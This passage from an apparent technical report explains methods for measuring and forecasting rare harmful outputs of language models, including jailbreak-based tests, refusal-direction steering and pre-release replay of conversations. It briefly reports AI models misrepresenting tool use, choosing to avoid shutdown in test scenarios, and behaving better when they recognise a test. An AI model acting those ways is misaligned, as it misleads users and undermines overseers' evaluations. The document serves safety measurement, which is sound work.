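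Removing more of it produces more harmful answers, but also makes the altered model's outputs less like the original's, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues used two further settings to limit this. One mixes the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. The other switches back to the original model after the first few tokens, since a model that has started to comply will often continue. The ratios for all later tokens are then exactly 1. If the two models are mixed equally and the switch comes after three tokens, no output can have a weight above 2³, or 8.

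They chose the settings by the cross-entropy method. They first generated outputs with many random combinations of settings and kept those that the judge flagged as harmful. They weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random mixture, so that together the outputs represented the original model's own failures. Then they scored every combination of settings:

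score = sum over harmful outputs of weight × ln(probability of the output with these settings)

The combination with the highest score comes closest to the ideal altered model. A combination that makes an important failure nearly impossible gets a very low score, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. But a kind of failure that never appeared in the first set of outputs has no effect on the score. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used them for all the requests.

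With 1,000 outputs per request, most of the estimates were close to the rates counted in 10,000 ordinary outputs. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs, whereas 500 ordinary outputs would contain no failures 95% of the time.

They also tested two models on innocent but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at estimating how often the models invented facts or agreed with users just to please them. Its advantage was larger for the second behaviour, which was rarer.

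### Checking the estimates

The reference rates in this study are uncertain. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 outputs. When Angell and colleagues compared the two estimates request by request, they left out requests with a reference rate of zero. For requests with a true rate of one in 10,000, the remaining reference rates are 58% too high on average, so agreeing with them is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Some of the study's estimates are below one in a billion, which is too low to check with the study's data.

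Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B while testing a competing method of their own. Averaged over five runs of 1,024 outputs each, the rerun method's estimates were 1.79% for a disinformation request (reference rate 2.59%) and 2.13% for a harassment request (reference rate 3.79%). Its estimate for a request about illegal goods was 0.57%, more than twice the reference rate of 0.25%.

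Importance sampling seems to have done poorly in this rerun, but the altered model failed less often than the original on the first two requests, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't find good settings within their budget. These failures are also common enough to count directly. The same number of ordinary outputs would typically have given errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the rival method.

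Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, choosing ones whose probability they could calculate another way, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. To get a reference rate, they generated ordinary texts and added up the word's probability at each step instead of counting how often the model produced it. They retrained the model's weights to make the word more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities.

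After training, the method needed only 128 outputs per estimate for 60 words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. On average across the words, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. Even counting the 38,400 outputs per word used in training, the method needed over 800 times fewer outputs than plain sampling at these probabilities.

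This shows that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, at least for a small model and a simple event. The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. For three words that could appear in any order, with a probability of about one in 270,000, the method needed only 11 times less computation than plain sampling. For an event that happened once in about 390 texts, it needed about 60 times more, because the training was unnecessary. Training would also be harder for a leak or a harmful answer than for a word, because it can raise a word's probability directly.

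### The effect of rewording

Like the xenophobia request described earlier, a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had a much higher estimated failure rate when another model reworded it. Angell and colleagues estimated Llama-3.1-8B's rate at about one in seven million for the original wording and one in 700 for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14% when the question asked about ways to "degrade" someone instead.

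The low ends of these ranges are the least reliable numbers in the study, since an altered model that misses the main way of failing also produces a very low estimate. The high ends are easier to verify. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original wording of each, then did the same for its most harmful paraphrase:

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
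|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase would make less difference. Still, the retailer needs a separate estimate for each wording, because an estimate for "Where is my parcel going?" may not apply to "What address do you have for my parcel?". Estimating the rate across all its customers' prompts is a further problem.

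### Adding up the failing branches

Nazeri and colleagues work directly with the probabilities instead of sampling at random. They treat all possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The failing branches have a total probability of p, so the total for the failing branches in any part of the tree is a lower bound on p. In the parcel example, finding "To 14 Elm" shows that p is at least 0.00171. Also finding "Elm Street 14" raises the bound to 0.00191.

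This bound doesn't need a confidence level, because it comes from adding up the probabilities of branches rather than from a random sample. It is certain as long as the judge is right about the branches and the search counts none of them twice. It applies to the temperature and sampling cut-off that the search used.

The search can stop following a branch as soon as the judge flags it, provided that nothing later in the output could make it acceptable. It then counts the branch's whole probability, which includes every possible continuation. This works for the retailer's leak, because a reply that has already given out the namesake's address can't take it back. (A filter that blocks the whole reply could, so the bound describes the model without that filter.)

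To decide which parts of the tree to explore, Nazeri and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, much as Angell and colleagues did to find their refusal direction. Their search favours partial answers that have a high probability and produce internal activity similar to that of the harmful answers. It repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer by its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. This uses half of the computing budget, and the search uses the rest to complete promising answers by always adding the most likely token. The bound is still valid if the search is poorly guided, though it may be lower than necessary.

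A lower bound can refute a claim of safety. If the retailer has promised that this prompt leaks less than once in 1,000 replies, finding "To 14 Elm" is enough to disprove it. But a low bound can't support the promise, because the search may have missed the branches where failures occur. With a bound of one in a billion, the true rate could be one in a billion or 10%.

Supporting a claim that p is small requires an upper bound, which the tree search could provide only by adding up the probabilities of harmless outputs instead. In the parcel example, replies beginning "To 9 Oak" have a total probability of 0.873, so if all of them are harmless, p is at most 0.127. To show that p is below one in 10,000, the search would have to find harmless replies with a total probability above 99.99%. This might be possible for an assistant that gives short, predictable replies, but not for one that writes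 freely.

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven tests on three open models and gave each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. The table shows five of the tests, run at a temperature of 1.0 with 20 next tokens considered at each step. The fourth column gives the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from plain sampling.

| Request | Model | Harmful share in plain sampling | Lower end of interval | Bound from the tree |
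|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive | Phi-4 | 0% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ingredients of an explosive | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ingredients of an explosive | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 0.06% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Software for hacking Wi-Fi | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 2.7% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, the search proved that harmful answers were possible when plain sampling had found none. However, 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen to a hundred ordinary answers, so plain sampling had little chance of finding rare failures. In the last two rows, plain sampling gave a far more useful result. The lower bound for the Wi-Fi request is correct, but the real rate is probably more than a hundred trillion times higher.

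The gap is so large because any particular long answer has a tiny probability, even when its content is typical. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Failures that are common in total can therefore be spread over a vast number of answers, each improbable, and the search finds only a few of them. The search works better when an output fails within its first few tokens, as the parcel reply does.

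The bound also depends on the search settings. For the third row, considering 10 tokens at each step instead of 20 lowered the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁷, with the same model and request.

In most of these tests, the judge was a list of words. For the bank request, the list included "gun" and "fire", so an answer that advised against carrying a gun would count as harmful. The bound is therefore certain only for the rate of answers containing those words. A person can correct this fairly easily by reading the branches that contribute most to the bound and subtracting any harmless ones.

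### Copying promising replies

Liu and colleagues' own method, the weighted ensemble, samples only from the original model. It starts many replies with equal weights and pauses them at regular intervals to group them by how likely they seem to fail. It copies replies in groups that have few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights to keep each group's total the same. More of the remaining computation then goes to continuing replies with unusual beginnings. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that fail, and it is right on average however the groups are chosen.

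One test used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method, which grouped partial stories by the model's internal activity at first and by the judge's score later, needed about half as many outputs as plain sampling. Single estimates still varied by more than the failure rate itself. Grouping by the judge's score alone needed more than twice as many outputs as plain sampling, presumably because the first few words of a story seldom show how it will end.

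The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Suppose the retailer first counted only leaked addresses, then decided to also count confirming that someone has an account. An altered model tuned to leak addresses might almost never confirm an account. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of change by lowering the judge's threshold after generating the stories, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method, using the old outputs, estimated 0.012%. The versions of the weighted ensemble based on internal activity all gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

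### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access it needs | What it assumes | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Permission to send the prompt many times | Outputs are independent | Finds too few failures to count |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights, and a way to make it fail more often | The altered model covers every important way of failing | Misses a kind of failure, or a few huge weights dominate |
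| Weighted ensemble | The ability to stop replies and continue them, and ideally the model's internal activity | Partial replies show early signs of failure | Varies widely from one run to the next |
| Tree search | Exact token probabilities, and internal activity to guide the search | Later text can't undo a failure | Gives a bound far below the true rate |

For a safety decision, underestimating the failure rate is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, and importance sampling tends to underestimate when it misses a kind of failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the prompts are random and the model always takes its top-scoring token. On this problem, importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare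 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026). In that paper's tests, a method that tended to overestimate scored best when underestimates were penalised heavily, but not when both errors were penalised equally.

The judge's errors affect every method, but false alarms are especially harmful in importance sampling. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the altered model fails half the time, so a typical failure has a weight of 0.0002. An ordinary refusal might have a weight of about 1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 outputs, it adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. The tester should have a person read the flagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights. This won't catch failures the judge misses, which are left out of the estimate.

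The published tests also involve much shorter texts than many current systems produce. Angell and colleagues used single questions and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning and to whole conversations, but they haven't tested these extensions. The weight would then include a ratio for every token of the reasoning and of each reply, and the extra ratios could make the weights very unstable. For conversations, the tester would also need a program to simulate the user.

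### What an outside tester can do

A regulator or business customer can often send prompts to a model but not see its probabilities or internal activity. This rules out importance sampling and the tree search in the forms described here, but plain sampling still works. By the rule of three, 300,000 outputs from one prompt with no failures would put that prompt's failure rate below one in 100,000.

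Refuting a claim takes far fewer outputs than confirming it. Suppose a developer says that a prompt fails less than once in 100,000 times, and a tester finds two confirmed failures in 1,000 outputs. If the claim were true, the chance of finding at least two failures would be at most about one in 20,000. The tester can also run a small test of 100 outputs from each of 25 paraphrases. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that the tester will often find a wording that fails much more readily, though this doesn't measure the failure rate for the original wording.

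A tester can also split a tiny probability into larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that defines a series of increasingly severe events and estimates how often each occurs given the one before. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the last event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester never estimates anything rarer than one in ten. This requires a score for how close an output is to failing and a way to generate more cases that have reached each level. The retailer's assistant either leaks an address or doesn't, so the tester would have to invent intermediate steps, such as opening the wrong record.

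The tester can also ask the developer to run importance sampling with the tester's prompts and judge, then hand over the failing outputs and their weights. The tester can read the outputs to see whether they are real failures, and can check the method on a few prompts whose failures are common enough to count directly. Angell and colleagues made a similar check, comparing their estimates for the most harmful paraphrases with the results of 200 ordinary outputs each. A large disagreement on those prompts would be a good reason to reject the estimates for much rarer failures, though agreement wouldn't prove them right.

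## Forecasting failures in a large deployment from a small test

The retailer's customers ask about thousands of different orders in thousands of different wordings, and each prompt has its own failure probability, p. Before release, the retailer might estimate p for 1,000 of these prompts, then want to know what to expect from the next 40,000 or the next million.

### Why a few prompts carry most of the risk

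Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the assistant leak half the time, and every other prompt makes it leak once in a million replies. A day's 40,000 conversations would include about four of the bad prompts. On average, those would cause two leaks, and all the other conversations together would cause 0.04.

A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones. If it includes none, the retailer would expect one leak every 25 days instead of two a day, even if it measured p exactly for every prompt in the test. A useful forecast therefore has to cover prompts riskier than any in the test.

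Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such forecasts by studying how quickly risk rises among the riskiest test prompts. They forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p among n random prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose p is above a chosen threshold, such as 10%. It counts only prompts that fail fairly regularly.
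- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each of n prompts once. It follows from the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate p for each prompt.

In the example, the worst-query risk for a day is almost always 50%, the behaviour frequency at a 10% threshold is one in 10,000, and the aggregate risk for a day is 87%.

### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

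The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m random test prompts.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but can take any value, so extending a line of scores never gives a probability above 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of their rarity. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score has a rarity of one in 1,000 and the tenth highest has a rarity of one in 100.
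4. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n prompts.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 prompts and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line. The table shows four of them and two forecasts:

| Rarity | Where the value comes from | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Tenth highest in the test | 0.001% | −2.443 |
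| 1 in 200 | Fifth highest | 0.005% | −2.290 |
| 1 in 500 | Second highest | 0.032% | −2.086 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest | 0.1% | −1.933 |
| 1 in 40,000 | Forecast for one day | 4.7% | −1.114 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Forecast for 25 days | 22% | −0.400 |

The line is score = 0.2218 × ln n − 3.465, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.6. The riskiest prompt in a day of real use should leak in about 1 of 21 replies, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest prompt in the test.

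The same line gives the other two quantities. It reaches p = 10% at a rarity of one in 141,000, so the retailer should expect about two prompts a week that leak at least that often. Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They draw prompts of random rarity, taking p from the test for ordinary prompts and from the line for rarer ones. If the other 990 test prompts almost never leak, the chance of at least one leak in a day is about 30%. Averaging p over the test prompts would have given less than 7%, because most of the risk comes from prompts that are more likely to leak than any in the test.

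The method assumes that the line is straight. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel, the highest score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern because searching more prompts for the worst one resembles training a model for longer, and a model's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of training. This analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so confidence in the method has to rest on how accurate its forecasts have been.

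With only ten points, chance can also move the line a lot. If the riskiest prompt in the example had leaked 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for the day would have at least tripled.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models before and after safety training. In other experiments, the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

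Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. A simpler method, tested for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The line underestimated the true risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which is an advantage when deciding whether to release a model.

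A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold. Since 72% of forecasts were within tenfold, the others must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Larger tests reduced the average miss, from about a hundredfold with 100 test prompts to about twentyfold with 1,000.

The line did best at forecasting behaviour frequency. When the test contained few or no prompts above the threshold, Jones and colleagues found that the line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six. The bell curve's were off by a factor of thousands, because a small error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in the number of prompts forecast to cross a threshold.

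Most of these results use proxies for harmful answers. For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. A computer can calculate this in a single pass, without sampling, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. For behaviour frequency, p was the probability of a key word from that sentence, given the words before it. An attacker could exploit this probability only if the service let users write the beginning of the model's answer. These proxies can show whether risk grows along a line, but not how often a model gives harmful help.

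A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real failures, though the researchers still judged answers only by a keyword rule. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest p were off by 17 percentage points on average and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how a business's instructions to a model might lead it to make bad choices, such as avoiding a shutdown. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions and gave the model multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability above 50%, but in those cases the errors rose to 14 points,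 and to 18 for the bell curve. The option a model chooses in an invented scenario may also differ from what it does when it can act.

### Forecasts based on judged answers

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates of how often each prompt produced an answer that their judge considered harmful. They then forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have a p above a threshold τ:

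P(worst p above τ) = 1 − (share of prompts with p at or below τ)ⁿ

For example, if 0.1% of prompts have a p above 10%, there is an 86% chance that 2,000 new prompts will include at least one of them. To test the formula, they estimated the share from a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. The resulting forecasts agreed well with the other 70% at different thresholds.

This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' in two ways. The new set was little more than twice the size of the test set. And because the split was random, nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the forecasts covered new wordings but hardly any new requests. The formula also needs a fitted tail, such as the straight line, to forecast values of p higher than any in the test. If the tester instead takes the share directly from the test, and no test prompt has a p above 10%, the forecast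 for that threshold is zero for any number of prompts.

### Failures that repeat on the same inputs

Some prompts are much riskier than others for reasons that a tester can find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in school mathematics problems. They wrote templates with blanks for names and numbers and filled in the blanks to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. They gave each model every version several times and counted a failure when the most common answer was wrong.

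In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one case the model correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of another model's failures on a problem about sugar and water, and 81% of a third model's on a problem about areas, where it kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

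Kim and colleagues used these patterns to estimate failure rates with fewer questions. They first sampled questions evenly and noted which values appeared in the failures. They then moved the sampling a tenth of the way towards those values and repeated this for ten rounds. Angell and colleagues tuned their altered model in much the same way, but that changed how the model answered, while Kim and colleagues changed only which questions they asked. They always kept some even sampling, and used importance sampling to recover the true rate.

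In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer questions. Most reductions were less than fivefold, and in a few cases there was none. The best case was the area problem with a majority vote of 16 answers. With eight answers the reduction was about threefold, and with four there was almost none.

Most of the model's rare mistakes on random versions of the juggling problem come from one repeatable weakness, though they look random until the tester sorts them by the numbers in the question. The retailer could sort its leaks the same way, for example by how many records the search returned or whether two customers shared a surname. If most leaks had one feature in common, the retailer would know which prompts to test and repair first.

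Part of the clustering comes from how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. Taking a majority removes one-off errors, so the 82% is not a share of all the model's wrong answers. They warn that their method may work less well on single answers, which are what the retailer's customers receive. The tests also used small models and problems whose features were easy to list, and nobody can list every feature of a customer's message as easily.

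### When the test misses the worst prompts

Clustering helps a tester who knows where to look, but it can make a forecast from a random test far too low. In the example where one prompt in 10,000 leaks half the time, a test without any of those prompts would give ten identical scores. Those scores would give no sign of the far riskier prompts, so a forecast based on them would stay at one in a million for any number of conversations. The line works when the riskiest prompts are extreme versions of those in the test, but not when they fail for a different reason and the test has no example of them.

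All these forecasts also require future prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who write many prompts without learning from the results, so their forecasts don't cover adaptive attackers. Ordinary users' prompts also change, especially when a new model or tool lets them do something new.

Developers can address some of these problems by testing on recent conversations and checking their forecasts after release.

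### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecasts a model's failures before release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They then use an automated judge to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, they use the same judge to check real conversations with the new model.

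The new model writes only one reply, so the user never has to respond to it. This avoids the main difficulty in replaying a whole conversation. But the earlier replies still come from the old model, so the method can miss problems that build up over several replies. In early experiments, simulating more replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Replayed conversations also look more like real use to the model than ordinary tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of standard evaluation material as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers.

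OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the replay system and registered new ones in April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Across all the models studied, the paper reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around ten times larger.

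For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Overall, though, the replays were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know before release which kinds those will be.

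The largest error involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulation caused most of the large errors, and that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

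Tools are a common source of such differences, because a search may return different results during the replay. In a separate test on coding tasks, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When they gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, a judge could no longer tell simulated work from real work. The retailer would need a copy of its customer database from the time of each conversation. Otherwise, repeating an old question might not return the two customers whose shared name caused the leak.

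Replays can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The retailer could replay five days of traffic (200,000 conversations) and still learn little about a leak that happens once a month. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to prompts.

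### Forecasts that others can check

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol will break OpenAI's harassment policy, and that the rate of disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The simulation's median error was down to a factor of 1.2, but this was measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't include errors caused by users changing what they ask.

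Checking a forecast also requires measuring failures the same way throughout. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated a harassment rate of 0.056%, or 56 in 100,000, for the previous model. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is less than a sixth of that, but most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate. When it replayed conversations with both models in July, it found no significant difference in harassment. OpenAI acknowledges that because of such changes it could not fairly check the April forecasts against what happened.

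Comparing two models in the same simulation avoids part of this problem, since many of the simulation's errors affect both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's employees, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks, but it does not show how often Astra will fail for customers.

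Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. An outside tester could use this method to learn something about how the retailer's model chats, but the model's leaks begin with searches of the retailer's customer records, and WildChat contains no such searches.

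## Guarantees from proofs and from ordinary code

Tests and forecasts give the retailer an estimate of how often its assistant leaks. Researchers also publish certificates, which are bounds on failure backed by a proof or a statistical guarantee. A certificate may bound how often a model fails on a specified set of prompts, how often a judge is wrong, or how likely one particular reply is, whatever the prompt. Ordinary code can give a stronger guarantee than any of these certificates if it keeps other customers' records away from the model.

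### Certifying a specified set of prompts

A confidence bound is valid only if the prompts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which testers often describe only loosely. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying that distribution precisely. The tester's program picks items at random from a network, such as a drug and the diseases it treats, and inserts them into a prompt template. Each run starts afresh, which keeps the prompts independent. The software sends the prompts to the model, collects a judge's verdicts and computes a bound, for example by the Clopper–Pearson method. The retailer could write a program that picks a customer, a second customer with the same surname and one of several ways to ask about a parcel.

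The certificate applies only to the prompts that the program can produce, and a small change to the program can change the result completely. In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, 200 simulated road scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible. It always was. In clear weather, the 95% interval for correct answers was 78% to 88%. In heavy rain it was 3% to 10%. (They call this a critical safety risk, although a car that followed the wrong answers would only have missed a safe turn.)

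Chaudhary and colleagues also combined a statistical bound with a proof about each prompt. The proof comes from a search method described in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). Like the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues, this method builds replies token by token, but it always extends the most probable unfinished reply and adds up the probabilities of harmless replies as well as failing ones. It therefore gives an upper bound on p as well as a lower one. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unfinished replies. Both bounds depend on the judge being right.

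In this experiment, each prompt contained a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, followed by a request for somebody's email address that used text from the published emails of the energy company Enron. For each of ten requests, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prompts with different jailbreak mixtures and ran BEAVER on every prompt. Only the step from those 50 prompts to all the prompts the program could produce is statistical. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the intervals for the chance of a leak averaged 24% to 48% over the ten requests. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they averaged 10% to 61%. Each interval has 95% confidence, but the average of the ten doesn't necessarily have the same confidence.

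These rates also depend on the sampling settings. BEAVER uses the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. When Chaudhary and colleagues drew one reply per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval for the rate of safe replies was 94% to 99% for both models. An operator who uses the default settings would learn more from that simple test than from BEAVER's proof.

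Testing 50 prompts can reveal that a model leaks often, but it is too small a sample to establish that leaks are rare. Even if BEAVER proved that none of the 50 could cause a leak, by the rule of three up to 6% of the program's other prompts could still cause one every time. The retailer would need the same result on about 30,000 prompts to lower that limit to one in 10,000.

### Certifying the judge

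*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of a judge that checks another model's replies. Testers usually measure this rate on labelled examples that the judge didn't see in training, because its score on the training examples is likely to be too high. But labelled examples can be scarce. PAC-Bayes theory lets testers compute a bound from the training examples themselves, provided that training changed the judge only in a simple way.

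The measure of simplicity is the number of bits needed to describe the change. Lamb and colleagues start with an existing safety judge, train only a few numbers and then round them coarsely. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the whole change fits into 80 bits. At most 2⁸⁰ different judges have descriptions of that length. With enough examples, it is unlikely that even one of them looks much better on the examples than it really is. A simpler and looser formula than theirs shows how this works:

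true error rate ≤ error rate on the n examples + √((bits × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

The ln 20 comes from the 95% confidence level. With 80 bits, the margin is 19 percentage points on the study's smallest data set (792 examples) and one point on its largest (300,567 examples). LoRA, a common way to adapt a model, needs at least 800,000 bits on the largest data set, which raises the margin to at least 96 points and makes the bound useless.

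Lamb and colleagues used their tighter formula to certify upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the error rates of five judges on the largest data set. These error rates combine missed failures with false alarms, so they provide little information about rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a leak, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 0.01% of the time, yet it misses every leak. The retailer would need a separate bound on the share of leaks that the judge misses.

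The certificate also assumes that future replies come from the same source as the examples. A change to the assistant's weights, sampling settings, instructions or mix of prompts breaks this assumption. If the retailer rewrites the assistant's instructions, someone has to collect and label new examples and compute the bound again, even though the judge hasn't changed.

### A bound for every possible prompt

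An attacker can write prompts that no tester's program would produce. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, with a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

The system uses two models. The working model reads the prompt x and proposes a reply y, which it had probability L(y|x) of writing. The developer trains a much smaller reference model only on texts about the permitted subject. The reference model never sees the prompt, and it gives the reply a probability G(y). The software accepts the reply only if

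L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

Here N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a setting. With k = 1, the working model can give each token, on average, up to twice the probability the reference model gives it. If the reply fails the test, the working model generates another. After T failed replies, the system declines to answer.

Suppose the retailer uses this system with k = 1. For a reply of ten tokens, L can be at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times G. These probabilities are invented:

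| Reply | Prompt | L | G | L / G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery date | An ordinary question | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | Accepted |
| A tip for tax fraud | A successful jailbreak | 0.9 | 10⁻³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ | Rejected |
| The same tip | An unrelated question | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 | Accepted |

In the last row, the tip passes the test only because the working model almost never proposes it. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the tip more likely, the software rejects it. This leads to the bound:

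P(the system sends y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

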